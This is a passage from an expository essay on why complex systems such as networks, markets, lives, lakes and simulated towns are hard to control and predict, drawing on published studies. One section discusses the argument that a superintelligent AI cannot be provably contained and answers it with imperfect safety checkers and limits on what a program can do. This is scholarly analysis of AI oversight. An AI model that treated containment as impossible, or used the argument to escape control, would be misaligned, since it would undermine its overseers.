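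That inference depends heavily on the qualifier "in principle". A driver share of 1.3% is one driver in a firm of 77 people, and nobody runs a firm by influencing a single employee. The model assumes that people respond in fixed proportion to what they receive and that the outsider can send signals of any size.

### How many inputs control really takes

Biologists were the first to object. Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, pointed out that experimenters had already turned one type of cell into another by acting on five or fewer genes out of about 30,000. Liu and colleagues replied that reprogramming moves a cell between a few stable states, which is much easier than moving it between any two states. In the hub example, one input is enough if differences among the leaves don't matter. Liu and colleagues also conceded that their maps of gene regulation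 were very incomplete. They estimated that if better maps contained ten times as many links, the share of driver nodes would fall from about 80% to about 11%.

Because this figure can drop so far when the map improves, it is a poor guide to any particular system. This is a concern for anyone who applies the method to social questions, as *Controlling complex policy problems* (2017) does with policy models, because any arrow an analyst leaves out may change the answer.

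A more basic objection is that in the model of Liu and colleagues, a node with no incoming signal keeps its state for ever unless the map includes a link from the node to itself. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) argues that real nodes almost always drift back towards a resting state. Proteins break down and neurons return to rest, each at its own rate. Cowan and colleagues proved that with such dynamics a single input can control almost any network, provided that it feeds a set of nodes from which all the others can be reached.

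A single radio broadcast can affect ten listeners differently if they forget at different rates. If one listener forgets everything within an hour and another remembers for a month, the last hour of broadcasting affects both, but last week's affects only the second. A broadcaster who knows exactly how fast everyone forgets could vary the programme so that at noon on Friday each listener holds a different opinion, chosen by the broadcaster. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) accepts this result but notes that it depends on the rates being different. If all the nodes in a network drift at the same rate, as when all the listeners forget equally fast, controlling the network takes as many inputs as if none of them drifted.

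Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one input can steer a real network unreasonable and impractical, and took it as a sign that the test for controllability was too easy to pass. A system passes if it can be made to reach the target state, even if it leaves at once. Holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as quantities. Under a steady broadcast, the ten listeners' opinions again settle into fixed proportions to one another, so keeping all ten where the broadcaster wants them takes ten inputs.

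An intervention may also fail because no one can compute the control signal it needs, even though one exists. *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (Sun and Motter, 2013) reports attempts to compute these signals for random networks that were, in theory, controllable with one input. An attempt succeeded if the network ended within a millionth of a unit of its target. The success rate was zero with few inputs and jumped to nearly one as the number of inputs rose past roughly a fifth of the nodes. Higher numerical precision helped very little, because the difficulty grows exponentially as inputs are removed.

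An intervention may have little effect partly because the system might need to take an enormous detour to reach even a nearby state. A driver who is rolling forward and wants to be a metre further back must first stop and reverse, and a network with few inputs may need a long series of such manoeuvres. With inputs to 15% of the nodes, Sun and Motter found paths about 100,000 units long to targets a hundredth of a unit away. A linear model of a real system usually holds only near the starting point, so a path that long would leave the model's range almost immediately.

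Liu and Barabási report that the required effort also grows, roughly as $e^{N/N_D}$ in the direction that takes the most effort, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $N_D$ the number of inputs. For 100 nodes, ignoring constant factors, this is a 44-digit number with one input and about 150 with twenty. They add that engineers rarely use the signals that Sun and Motter calculated, because signals worked out in advance are very sensitive to noise and feedback is more practical. The failures therefore show that the minimum number of inputs is a bad estimate of how many an operator needs, not that large networks can't be steered. *Controlling network dynamics* (2020) still gives additional inputs as the remedy.

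### When somebody else steps in

Substitution happens when other actors do what one actor has stopped doing. Suppose a country closes oil fields that produced $q$ barrels a day. The price rises, other producers pump more, and consumers buy less. Let other producers add $s$ barrels a day for each dollar of price rise, and let consumers cut their use by $b$ barrels. The price stops rising when the two responses together fill the gap, at an increase of $q/(s+b)$ dollars. World consumption has then fallen by

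$$\frac{bq}{s+b} = \frac{q}{1 + s/b}.$$

This is the formula for compensating feedback with a gain of $s/b$. If other producers respond nine times as strongly to the price as consumers do, closing the fields reduces consumption by a tenth of what those fields produced.

The extent of substitution depends on whether others have the means, how long they need, and how good their replacement is. If an AI company holds back a model that three rivals could release next week, it changes very little. If the rivals need a year, the company delays the model by a year, even if they eventually replace it completely. People have a motive to exaggerate substitution, because believing "someone else would have done it" makes them more comfortable with their own conduct.

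Substitution reduces the influence of individuals more than that of groups. If five suppliers sell the same product, any one supplier's withdrawal may make no difference because the other four would fill the gap. But if all five withdraw together and nobody else can enter the market, the product disappears. The suppliers therefore have a great deal of influence as a group, but they have to agree to act together to use it.

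### When small interventions have large effects

Some small interventions do have large effects, and turning the dial of a thermostat is one of them. Let $R$ be the change in the dial setting and $d$ an outside push. In the proportional model the room then changes by

$$x = \frac{KR + d}{1+K}.$$

With $K = 9$, turning a thermostat's dial by one degree changes the room's temperature by 0.9 degrees, while a disturbance that would otherwise change it by one degree changes it by only 0.1. When Kennaway varied both a controller's set value and the disturbance at random, the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.998 with the set value and about zero with the disturbance. The same feedback that cancels most of the effect of other people's interventions lets the person at the dial control the temperature. In a society, an equivalent of the dial may be hard to find, and it may not exist where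 the compensation comes from thousands of people with separate aims.

Amplifying feedback makes small pushes effective, but the operator has to know the gain very precisely to predict the effect. Each change triggers more change in the same direction, which corresponds to a negative gain. With $K = -0.9$, the factor $1/(1+K)$ is 10, so the effect is ten times the push. If the gain could be anywhere between −0.85 and −0.95, the factor could be anywhere from about 7 to 20. With damping feedback, a 10% error in a gain of 9 only moves the factor between about 0.09 and 0.11. At a gain of −1 or beyond, the formula no longer applies, and the change keeps growing until something else stops it.

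A small change can also have a large effect if it takes a system past a threshold. A few extra cars can jam a busy motorway, but removing them may not get traffic moving again, so a driver who can cause a jam may be unable to clear it.

Amplification also increases the effect of disturbances from other sources. If the operator pushes by one unit and these disturbances are also about one unit, amplifying both by a factor of ten gives the operator no more control over the outcome than before.

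## Why the effect of an intervention may be unpredictable

An operator may be able to change a system greatly and still be unable to predict what a particular intervention will do. A tiny error in measuring the system may grow until it makes the forecast useless. Chance events early on may make the same system develop differently. The information needed for a good forecast may be missing, or nobody may know how to use it. Even with perfect information, working out what the system will do may take too long. These problems have different remedies, since better measurement helps a little against growing errors but not at all against chance events that haven't happened yet. Something usually remains predictable, such as an average, a range or the next few steps, and that may be all the operator needs.

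### Small errors that grow

Ecologists use the *logistic map* as a simple model of a population that breeds quickly when it is small and starves when it is crowded. If $x_n$ is the number of fish in a lake in year $n$, as a fraction of the most the lake could hold, then

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n),$$

where $r$ sets how fast the fish breed. There is no randomness in this rule. At $r = 4$, however, the population almost never settles down, and two lakes that start a millionth apart soon have nothing in common.

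| Year | First lake | Second lake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

On average the gap doubles every year until it is about as large as the populations themselves. An initial error $e$ therefore reaches a tenth after roughly

$$n = \log_2\frac{0.1}{e}$$

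years. For an error of one in a million, that is about 17 years. Someone who measured the fish a thousand times more accurately would gain only about 10 more years, because ten doublings already multiply an error by a thousand.

An operator who adds a millionth of the lake's capacity in fish at the start turns a bumper year 20 into a collapse. That is a great deal of influence. But to know beforehand that the extra fish would do this, the operator would have to know the starting population to within about a ten-millionth. With an error of a thousandth, forecasts fail after about seven years, and from then on the operator can't say whether adding the fish will help or hurt. (Operators who keep measuring can sometimes exploit this sensitivity and steer a chaotic system with small, repeated pushes.)

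The lake's averages are much easier to predict. From almost any starting point, the population averages half of capacity over the long run and is below a tenth of capacity in about one year in five. A fishing company can't find out whether year 1,000 will be bad, but it can work out how much money to keep in reserve for bad years. Some interventions also have predictable effects. If the operator can lower $r$ from 4 to 2, the population will settle at half of capacity within a few years, whatever it was before.

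All of these forecasts depend on the rule staying the same. In a real lake, the breeding rate drifts, and an intervention may change it by an unknown amount. If it does, the old averages are no longer a reliable guide.

### Early accidents that last

Path dependence can make an outcome unpredictable even if everyone knows the starting state exactly. Suppose a bag holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball without looking and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. Inspecting the bag beforehand doesn't help, because it always starts with the same two balls. Before the first draw, the share after 10,000 draws is as uncertain as the share after 100, because each draw affects all later ones and so early luck doesn't average out.

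*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) looked for this effect in people. The study's website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it. In the independent condition, they saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters randomly divided these participants among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero. This let them watch the same market develop eight times, which is impossible with a real market.

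The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants in the social influence condition saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's market share across worlds. If $m_{i,j}$ is the share of all downloads in world $j$ that went to song $i$, and $W$ is the number of worlds, the song's unpredictability is the average difference over all pairs of worlds:

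$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|}{W(W-1)/2}.$$

Eight worlds form 28 pairs. If a song took 10% of downloads in four worlds and none in the other four, its share would differ by 10 percentage points in 16 of those pairs, which gives $u_i \approx 0.057$. A song with the same share in every world would have $u_i = 0$. The unpredictability of the whole market, $U$, is the average of $u_i$ over the 48 songs.

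In both experiments, $U$ was higher with social influence than between random halves of the independent group, and higher still in the second experiment, where the signal was stronger. Social influence also gave the most popular songs a larger share of downloads. *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009) tabulates the final counts. The top song took between 3.6% and 4.9% of downloads where participants chose independently, between 5.4% and 9.7% in the worlds with an unsorted grid, and between 12.8% and 19.3% in the worlds with a sorted list. An equal split would have given each song 2.1%.

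Salganik and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty is inherent in the process, and that no amount of knowledge about the songs or the participants would remove it. That is true if one knows only what the participants are like as a group. Someone who also knew when each person would arrive and how they would react to each count could presumably predict better, but no record company knows that. Quality still narrowed the range of outcomes, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The experiment also helps explain why hits look inevitable afterwards. People within any one world seemed to agree about which songs were good, and an observer who saw only that world would probably have attributed the agreement to the music.

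### Ranking by quality

Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, reply that the unpredictability came from how the website used social influence. They analyse a model of the same market in which each song has a quality $q_i$, the chance that someone who tries the song will download it. It also has a visibility $v_i$, which depends on its place in the list, and a current pull $a_i$, which is its initial appeal plus its downloads so far. The chance that the next download is of song $i$ is

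$$p_i = \frac{v_i\,a_i\,q_i}{\sum_j v_j\,a_j\,q_j}.$$

If all songs have the same quality and visibility, the market behaves like the bag of balls, and final shares depend on early luck. But if the songs keep their places in the list and one of them has a higher product $v_i q_i$ than any other, that song eventually takes the whole market with probability one. Ranking songs by quality guarantees that the best song wins, because it is also the most visible. Ranking by downloads instead gives the top place to whichever song happens to be ahead. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) points out that download counts then affect listeners in two ways, as information and through the song's position.

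Van Hentenryck and colleagues also ran 400 simulations of a market of 50 songs, each with 20,000 trials. When songs were ranked by quality, the best song always got the most downloads, and its total hardly varied from run to run. When they were ranked by downloads, the results were as unpredictable as one would expect from Music Lab.

This shows that social influence doesn't have to make a market unpredictable, but it is weaker evidence about real markets. The simulations didn't involve real people, and the theorem assumes that the website knows each song's quality and that quality is the same for every listener, which is a strange assumption about music. Van Hentenryck and colleagues argue that a website could learn quality quickly from a sample of users. They also acknowledge that if people follow market share more strongly, as in another model, any product can become the most popular.

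Abeliuk and colleagues tested a different ranking, which maximises expected downloads at each moment and estimates quality as it goes along. It left very little unpredictability when appeal and quality were unrelated, and more when the best songs had the least appealing names. The remaining uncertainty was about which of several nearly identical songs would get the most downloads, which matters little to a website that earns the same from each of them.

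The predictability also lets the owner of the ranking choose the winner, within limits, but it gives a band that wants a hit no more control than before. In the model, if a website permanently gives a song of quality 0.5 a visibility of 0.8 and a song of quality 0.6 a visibility of 0.4, the worse song wins, because $0.8 \times 0.5$ is greater than $0.4 \times 0.6$.

### Predicting the winner once the market is moving

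The logistic map is predictable only in the near future. In Music Lab, by contrast, nobody could predict at the start which song would win, but early leads tended to last, so the outcome became easier to predict once some songs were ahead.

It is less clear how early this happened. In *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009) waited until the mean number of downloads per song was 10% above the median, a sign that a few songs were pulling ahead, and then predicted that the leading song would win. Markets with sorted lists reached this point about 5% of the way through. They report that the prediction was correct in nine of ten markets. But when Ormerod and Glass applied almost the same rule to largely the same data, a sole leader at that point won in only four of the eight markets with sorted lists. In at least two others, the eventual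 winner was tied for the lead. The rule worked in one of the two further markets they tried.

The difference may come from how the two papers counted ties. Even the lower rate is impressive, because a random guess would be right one time in 48 and the successful leaders had only 7 to 13 downloads when the rule picked them. Colbaugh and colleagues also report that the first 15% of a market's history explained about 80% of the variation in final market share. That figure is less useful than it looks because it covers only each market's final top five songs, which a forecaster wouldn't have known in advance.

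By the time a record company can tell which song will win, the others are hard to rescue, but someone who controls what people see can apparently still boost a song that has fallen behind. In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity figures, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole.

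### What happened when researchers tried to predict lives

Researchers who cannot rerun history can still test how predictable outcomes are by trying as hard as possible to predict them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how American families were doing when a child was 15. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, gathered between the child's birth and age 9. They also had the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

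The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit (a measure of perseverance), eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. The organisers scored accuracy as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who gives every family the average scores 0.

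The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.2 corresponds to a reduction of only about 11% in the typical error. A simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all did well on some families and badly on others, and especially badly on those that were evicted.

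Predictions remained poor when researchers tested more outcomes and many more models. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri et al., 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median improvement in $R^2$ over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. These results are provisional because the researchers have so far used only half of the families and are keeping the rest for a final check. They used standard methods much like those of the Challenge. They did not test language models or newer models pre-trained on many different tables of data, and they say how well these would do is an open question.

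Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height ($R^2$ of 0.62), household income (0.53), and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent (0.63). These mostly change slowly or follow a regular course. Cantrell and colleagues also expected composite measures to be more predictable than single survey answers, because random variation in the parts should partly cancel out. The median $R^2$ was 0.06 for composite measures and 0.02 for single answers, so averaging within one family helped only a little.

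Low scores like these don't prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. The survey may have left out important facts, which can make predictable outcomes look random. In a study of births that Cantrell and colleagues cite, a small survey gave better predictions than a large population register, mainly because that survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. The sample of 4,242 families may also be too small to learn from, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, suggests that six years may be too long a gap.

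Poor prediction of individual outcomes also doesn't imply that social programmes have unpredictable effects. If half of a group of patients receive the drug that raises survival from 45% to 55%, knowing who received it predicts survival with an $R^2$ of only 0.01, worse than the median in Cantrell's study. Yet a large randomised trial could measure the drug's average effect accurately. Poor individual prediction is a problem for operators who need to choose whom to help. A city that wants to pay the rent of exactly the families who would otherwise lose their homes can't identify them six years ahead, but it may be able to predict quite well how much a general rent subsidy would reduce evictions.

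### When calculation takes too long

Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that, for many systems, predicting the state after a million steps takes as much computation as working through every step. He called this *computational irreducibility*. His best-known example, rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The resulting pattern looks random, and nobody has found a fast way to calculate the colour of the middle cell after a million steps, or proved that no such way exists.

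Irreducibility is a separate problem from chaos. The logistic map at $r = 4$ does have a shortcut. If $x_0 = \sin^2\theta$, then

$$x_n = \sin^2(2^n\theta),$$

so anyone can jump straight to year 1,000. The forecast still fails, because the formula multiplies any error in $\theta$ by $2^{1000}$. With rule 30 the starting row is known exactly, and anyone with a computer can predict the pattern by running the rule faster than the original. Irreducibility therefore matters most to an operator when the system is already as fast as any computer available to simulate it, or when nobody can make a good enough copy.

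Computational irreducibility concerns the exact details of a system's behavior. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of irreducible systems into blocks, looked for simpler rules that the blocks obeyed, and found that some of these systems become predictable at this coarser level. An operator who cares only about the blocks may therefore be able to predict their behavior without simulating every cell, but there is no general method for telling in advance which systems allow this.

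### What undecidability proves

Some questions about programs are harder still, because no method can answer them for every program, however long the method runs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that whether a program will ever stop is one such question. He reasoned that if a perfect checker for stopping existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do.

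*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. For any harmless program $P$, we could write a new program that runs $P$ and then, if $P$ stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if $P$ stops, so the checker could also be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine that can run any program.

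The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. It shows that no single checker gives the right answer for every program, which doesn't rule out finding the answer for any given program. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 and stops is plainly harmless, and engineers have proved useful properties of much longer programs, usually by writing them in a way that makes the proof possible. Every real computer also has a finite memory. If the memory holds $b$ bits and the machine receives no input, it must stop or start repeating itself within $2^b$ steps, so the question can be settled in principle. In practice $2^b$ is far too large, but the obstacle is the size of the calculation rather than undecidability.

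An operator can work with an imperfect checker. Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that answers "safe" only when it has a proof and "don't know" otherwise, and the operator can refuse to run any program that gets a "don't know". Some harmless programs will then never run, and if the checker is poor, these may include nearly all the useful ones. The theorem does not settle how restrictive this policy would be in practice for a given kind of program, including a trained model whose abilities surprised its developers. Operators can also limit what a program is able to do without predicting what it will try. For example, the owner of a program that can only switch a lamp on and off may have no idea when the lamp will be on, but knows that the program won't send emails.

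## What operators need to know and what they can know

In the attic example, the person downstairs has a working switch but still can't choose whether the light is on, because they can't see the bulb. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* gives an exact limit on how much a given amount of observation can help, but only for a single action that follows a reading. Real operators often get their readings late, and some parts of the system have no gauge. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how people cope with this by putting them in charge of simulated towns, firms and fire brigades, and on average these people have done badly.

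### What a reading is worth

*Open-loop control* means acting without information about the system's current state, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer. *Closed-loop control* means acting with such information, like a sprinkler with a moisture sensor. Let $X$ now stand for the state of the system before the operator acts, and $C$ for the action the controller picks. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

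Each $\Delta H$ is the uncertainty that the operator removes, measured as the entropy of the state before the action minus its entropy afterwards. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the most that an operator can remove without observing the state, and $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is what an operator removes after observing it. The last term, the mutual information between state and action, measures how closely the action follows the state. So each bit of information about the system lets the operator remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

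In the earlier example, a controller can only keep or flip a bit. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, acting without a reading removes no uncertainty, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}} = 0$. A controller with a perfect reading flips the bit whenever the reading is 1, which always leaves the bit at 0 and removes the full one bit of uncertainty.

Suppose instead that the reading is wrong one time in ten. The same rule now leaves the bit at 1 whenever the reading was wrong, so the uncertainty that remains is

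$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bit},$$

and the operator has removed only about 0.53 bit. In bits, this reading is worth little more than half a perfect one, although the operator still gets the desired result 90% of the time.

If the controller had a third action that, like the hand brake, worked without a reading and set the bit to 0, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ would be one bit and a reading would add nothing. At the other extreme, every available action may increase the uncertainty. In the chaotic lake with $r = 4$, small errors double each year on average, and Touchette and Lloyd show that small changes to $r$ can't hold the population in place if the operator makes them without measuring it. To keep the population within a narrow band with such changes, the operator needs about one bit of new information a year, which in practice means measuring the population every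 year to within half the width of the band.

The theorem limits how much uncertainty a controller can remove, not how well it achieves its owner's goal. If the owner wants the bit to be 0, a controller that always sets it to 1 removes all the uncertainty but is useless. The theorem also covers only one step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) calls the version for many steps "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. That version adds up the information each action carries about the state at that moment but leaves out what the controller remembers from earlier readings, so some strategies can exceed the limit.

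Bania proves a looser result that does hold over many steps. An operator can't do better on average than the best blind plan unless the actions depend on the state. Extra gauges therefore don't help an operator who does the same thing whatever they show.

Operators can also rely on a gauge too much. In one of Bania's examples, a quantity is off target by a random amount $x$, a gauge shows $x$ plus a random error $v$, and the operator makes one correction. If $s_x$ and $s_v$ are the variances of $x$ and $v$, the best correction removes only the fraction $s_x/(s_x+s_v)$ of what the gauge shows. When the two variances are equal, this fraction is a half, and the correction halves the mean squared error. An operator who instead removed the whole deviation shown would do no better than one who did nothing, because the gauge's error would replace the original deviation.

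### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, and the title became a slogan. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", nobody could control an economy without first understanding how it works.

In the theorem, a system is in some state $s$, the regulator responds with $r$, and the two together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest good regulators always respond to the same state in the same way, so the response is a function of the state, $r = h(s)$.

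To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to state $s$ and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to that outcome in state $s$, the entropy of the outcome would fall, so the regulator wasn't a good one. A good regulator can therefore mix responses to a state only when they lead to the same outcome, and then it can drop all but one without changing the outcome.

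Critics rightly object that this is much weaker than the slogan. The "model" is the function $h$, which could be a list of states with a response next to each. The function could even give the same response to every state, so a hand brake that a driver applies at any speed would count as a model of the car. The regulator in the theorem is also given the state and doesn't have to infer it. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that a regulator must tell two states apart if they need different responses.

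People can also control a system without being able to describe it. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) discusses an experiment in which the psychologist Donald Broadbent asked people to run a simulated city's transport by changing the interval between buses and the price of parking. Two linear equations governed the simulation. The participants controlled it satisfactorily but did very badly on questions about how it worked.

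### Late readings and hidden states

Models in the ordinary sense become useful when the operator can't see the current state. Suppose a storm leaves a reservoir 10 centimetres too high. Each day the operator lets out or takes in enough water to remove the whole gap that the gauge shows, and the level has changed by the next day. If $x_n$ is the gap on day $n$ and the gauge is one day behind, then

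$$x_{n+1} = x_n - x_{n-1}.$$

The table gives the gap in centimetres on each day. In the last row the operator corrects only a quarter of the gap shown.

| Gauge reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One day old | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Two days old | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
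| One day old, quarter corrected | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the gauge reading is one day old, the water level is right on day 2, but the gauge still shows it as 10 centimetres too high. The operator releases the same amount of water again, which leaves the reservoir 10 centimetres too low. The level keeps swinging forever, although there was only one storm and every correction matched the gauge exactly. If the reading is two days old, the swings get larger over time.

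The operator can avoid overshooting by making smaller corrections. With a one-day delay, the largest correction that avoids any overshoot is a quarter of the gap, but the level then recovers more slowly. The operator can do better by keeping a record of releases. On day 2 the gauge reads 10 centimetres too high, but an operator who remembers letting out 10 centimetres the day before can work out that the level is now right and do nothing. This requires a small model of the reservoir, because the operator has to know how old the reading is and how far a given release lowers the water.

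A *hidden state* is any part of a system's condition that affects what happens next but that the operator can't read. Simple examples are the water that has left the reservoir but not yet changed the reading, the goods a shop has ordered but not received, and the plans of employees who mean to resign next month.

Some hidden facts come to light only when the operator acts. Bania gives the example of a quantity that starts at 1 and should be 0. The operator can push it twice, but the lever may work backwards. If it is equally likely to work either way, a single push of size $u$ gives an expected squared error of

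$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+u)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u)^2 = 1 + u^2.$$

An operator who looks only one step ahead will therefore never touch the lever, and so will never find out which way it works. One who tries a push of 0.5 will see the quantity move to either 1.5 or 0.5. The result shows which way the lever works, so a second push can bring the quantity to exactly 0. The trial makes things worse half the time, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but much less so in a hospital.

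### Tanaland and Lohhausen

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began his experiments partly because of people who write to newspapers convinced that they could govern better than the politicians. He decided to let such people try (Dörner, 1983, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*), and built computer simulations in which they could see the consequences of their decisions and respond to them.

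Terse Systems' *The Logic of Failure* (2011), a blog post on Dörner's book of the same name, describes one simulation, Tanaland, in which players had dictatorial powers over a poor region in Africa and were asked to improve the inhabitants' wellbeing. They could review their policies six times in ten simulated years. They typically used artificial fertiliser to raise the food supply and improved medical care. More children were born, fewer people died, and for the first three sessions everything went well. Famine typically broke out in month 88, more than seven years in. The players had received good reports for years while creating a situation that couldn't last.

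The best-known simulation was Lohhausen, a small town with more than 2,000 linked variables. Participants acted as mayor for eight two-hour sessions, which covered ten simulated years. Buchner explains that the researchers deliberately kept the goal vague. The mayor only had to make sure the town prospered. Participants couldn't see the variables. They asked the experimenter questions and gave instructions on taxes, housing, working conditions and so on.

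Some mayors did well and some ruined the town. Dörner compared the best with the worst:

- The good mayors worked out what "prosper" should mean and kept to their priorities from one session to the next. The poor ones acted like a repair service, taking up whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropping it when another appeared.
- As the game went on, the good mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also tended to repeat the answers aloud, for instance that 353 school-leavers had no apprenticeship.
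- The good mayors made more decisions for each aim, so that a main measure had several others to support it. The poor ones made isolated decisions, and either jumped between topics or buried themselves in a detail.
- The good mayors stopped more often to think about their own way of working.

Players who did badly in Dörner's simulations tended to become aggressive or avoid the problem when under pressure. When factory output fell, some dismissed workers en masse or threatened to execute them for sabotage, and one player turned a village into a forced labour camp behind barbed wire. Others developed headaches, overslept and missed their appointments, or preferred to discuss the purpose of the experiment.

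Comparing the extremes makes the differences look larger than they would across all participants, and it can't show which habits caused success. A mayor whose town is doing well has more time for reflection than one with a crisis every month. Buchner notes a similar problem with self-confidence, which correlated with success in Lohhausen. The researchers measured it after the game, when the participants already knew how they had done.

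Dörner also told his audience that neither intelligence nor education explained who did well. However, Strohhecker reports in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* that later studies with more advanced tests found a medium-strong relationship between intelligence and performance in complex simulations.

### Fires, beer and bathtubs

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer used a simulation in which participants act as fire chiefs. Fires break out unpredictably across a map, and the chief must send units to limit the damage. Fire spreads while reports travel, so a chief who acts on an old report sends too few units or sends them to where the fire used to be. Strohhecker cites Brehmer's research as one of eight sources for the finding that people overlook feedback and misjudge time lags.

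The beer distribution game is a simpler test of the same weakness. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week, every player fills the orders they can and places an order with the next firm up the chain. They pay for beer in stock and for orders they can't fill, and both orders and deliveries take time to arrive. Strohhecker reports that when the management scholar John Sterman ran the game as an experiment in 1989, the average team's costs were ten times the benchmark. The reservoir example shows how this can happen. A player who runs short orders more beer, sees none arrive, orders more again, and a few weeks later has more than they can sell.

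Other simulations that Strohhecker mentions gave similar results. In one by Erling Moxnes, 74% of participants who had to manage an untouched stock of fish bought too many boats.

Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney then removed the feedback, delays and nonlinearity to find a task that people could do. This left a single *stock*, such as the water in a bathtub, with one flow in and one flow out. Many well-educated people still got it wrong. In one version, a graph shows how many people enter and leave a bank branch each minute, and participants must say when the branch was fullest. Suppose 9, 14, 8 and 5 people enter in four successive minutes, while 4, 6, 7 and 9 leave. The most people enter in the second minute, but the branch is fullest at the end of the third, because more people enter than leave in each minute until then.

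Strohhecker gave five such tasks to 79 final-semester business students in Germany. Their scores averaged 49% and ranged from 7% to 93%. He cites work by Matthew Cronin and colleagues in which the errors persisted whether the data came as graphs, tables or text. Modest payments didn't help, and people who repeated the tasks and learned their results improved only slowly.

Many writers have assumed that people run complex systems badly because they don't understand stocks and flows. Strohhecker tested this assumption. Before the bathtub tasks, the same students had managed the production of a pump part for 26 simulated weeks. The store held 4,000 units, customers wanted 1,000 a week, and a new batch took three weeks to make. Nothing was in production at the start, so the full store was misleading. A student who waited until the fourth week to start the first batch would have had nothing to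 sell for about two weeks.

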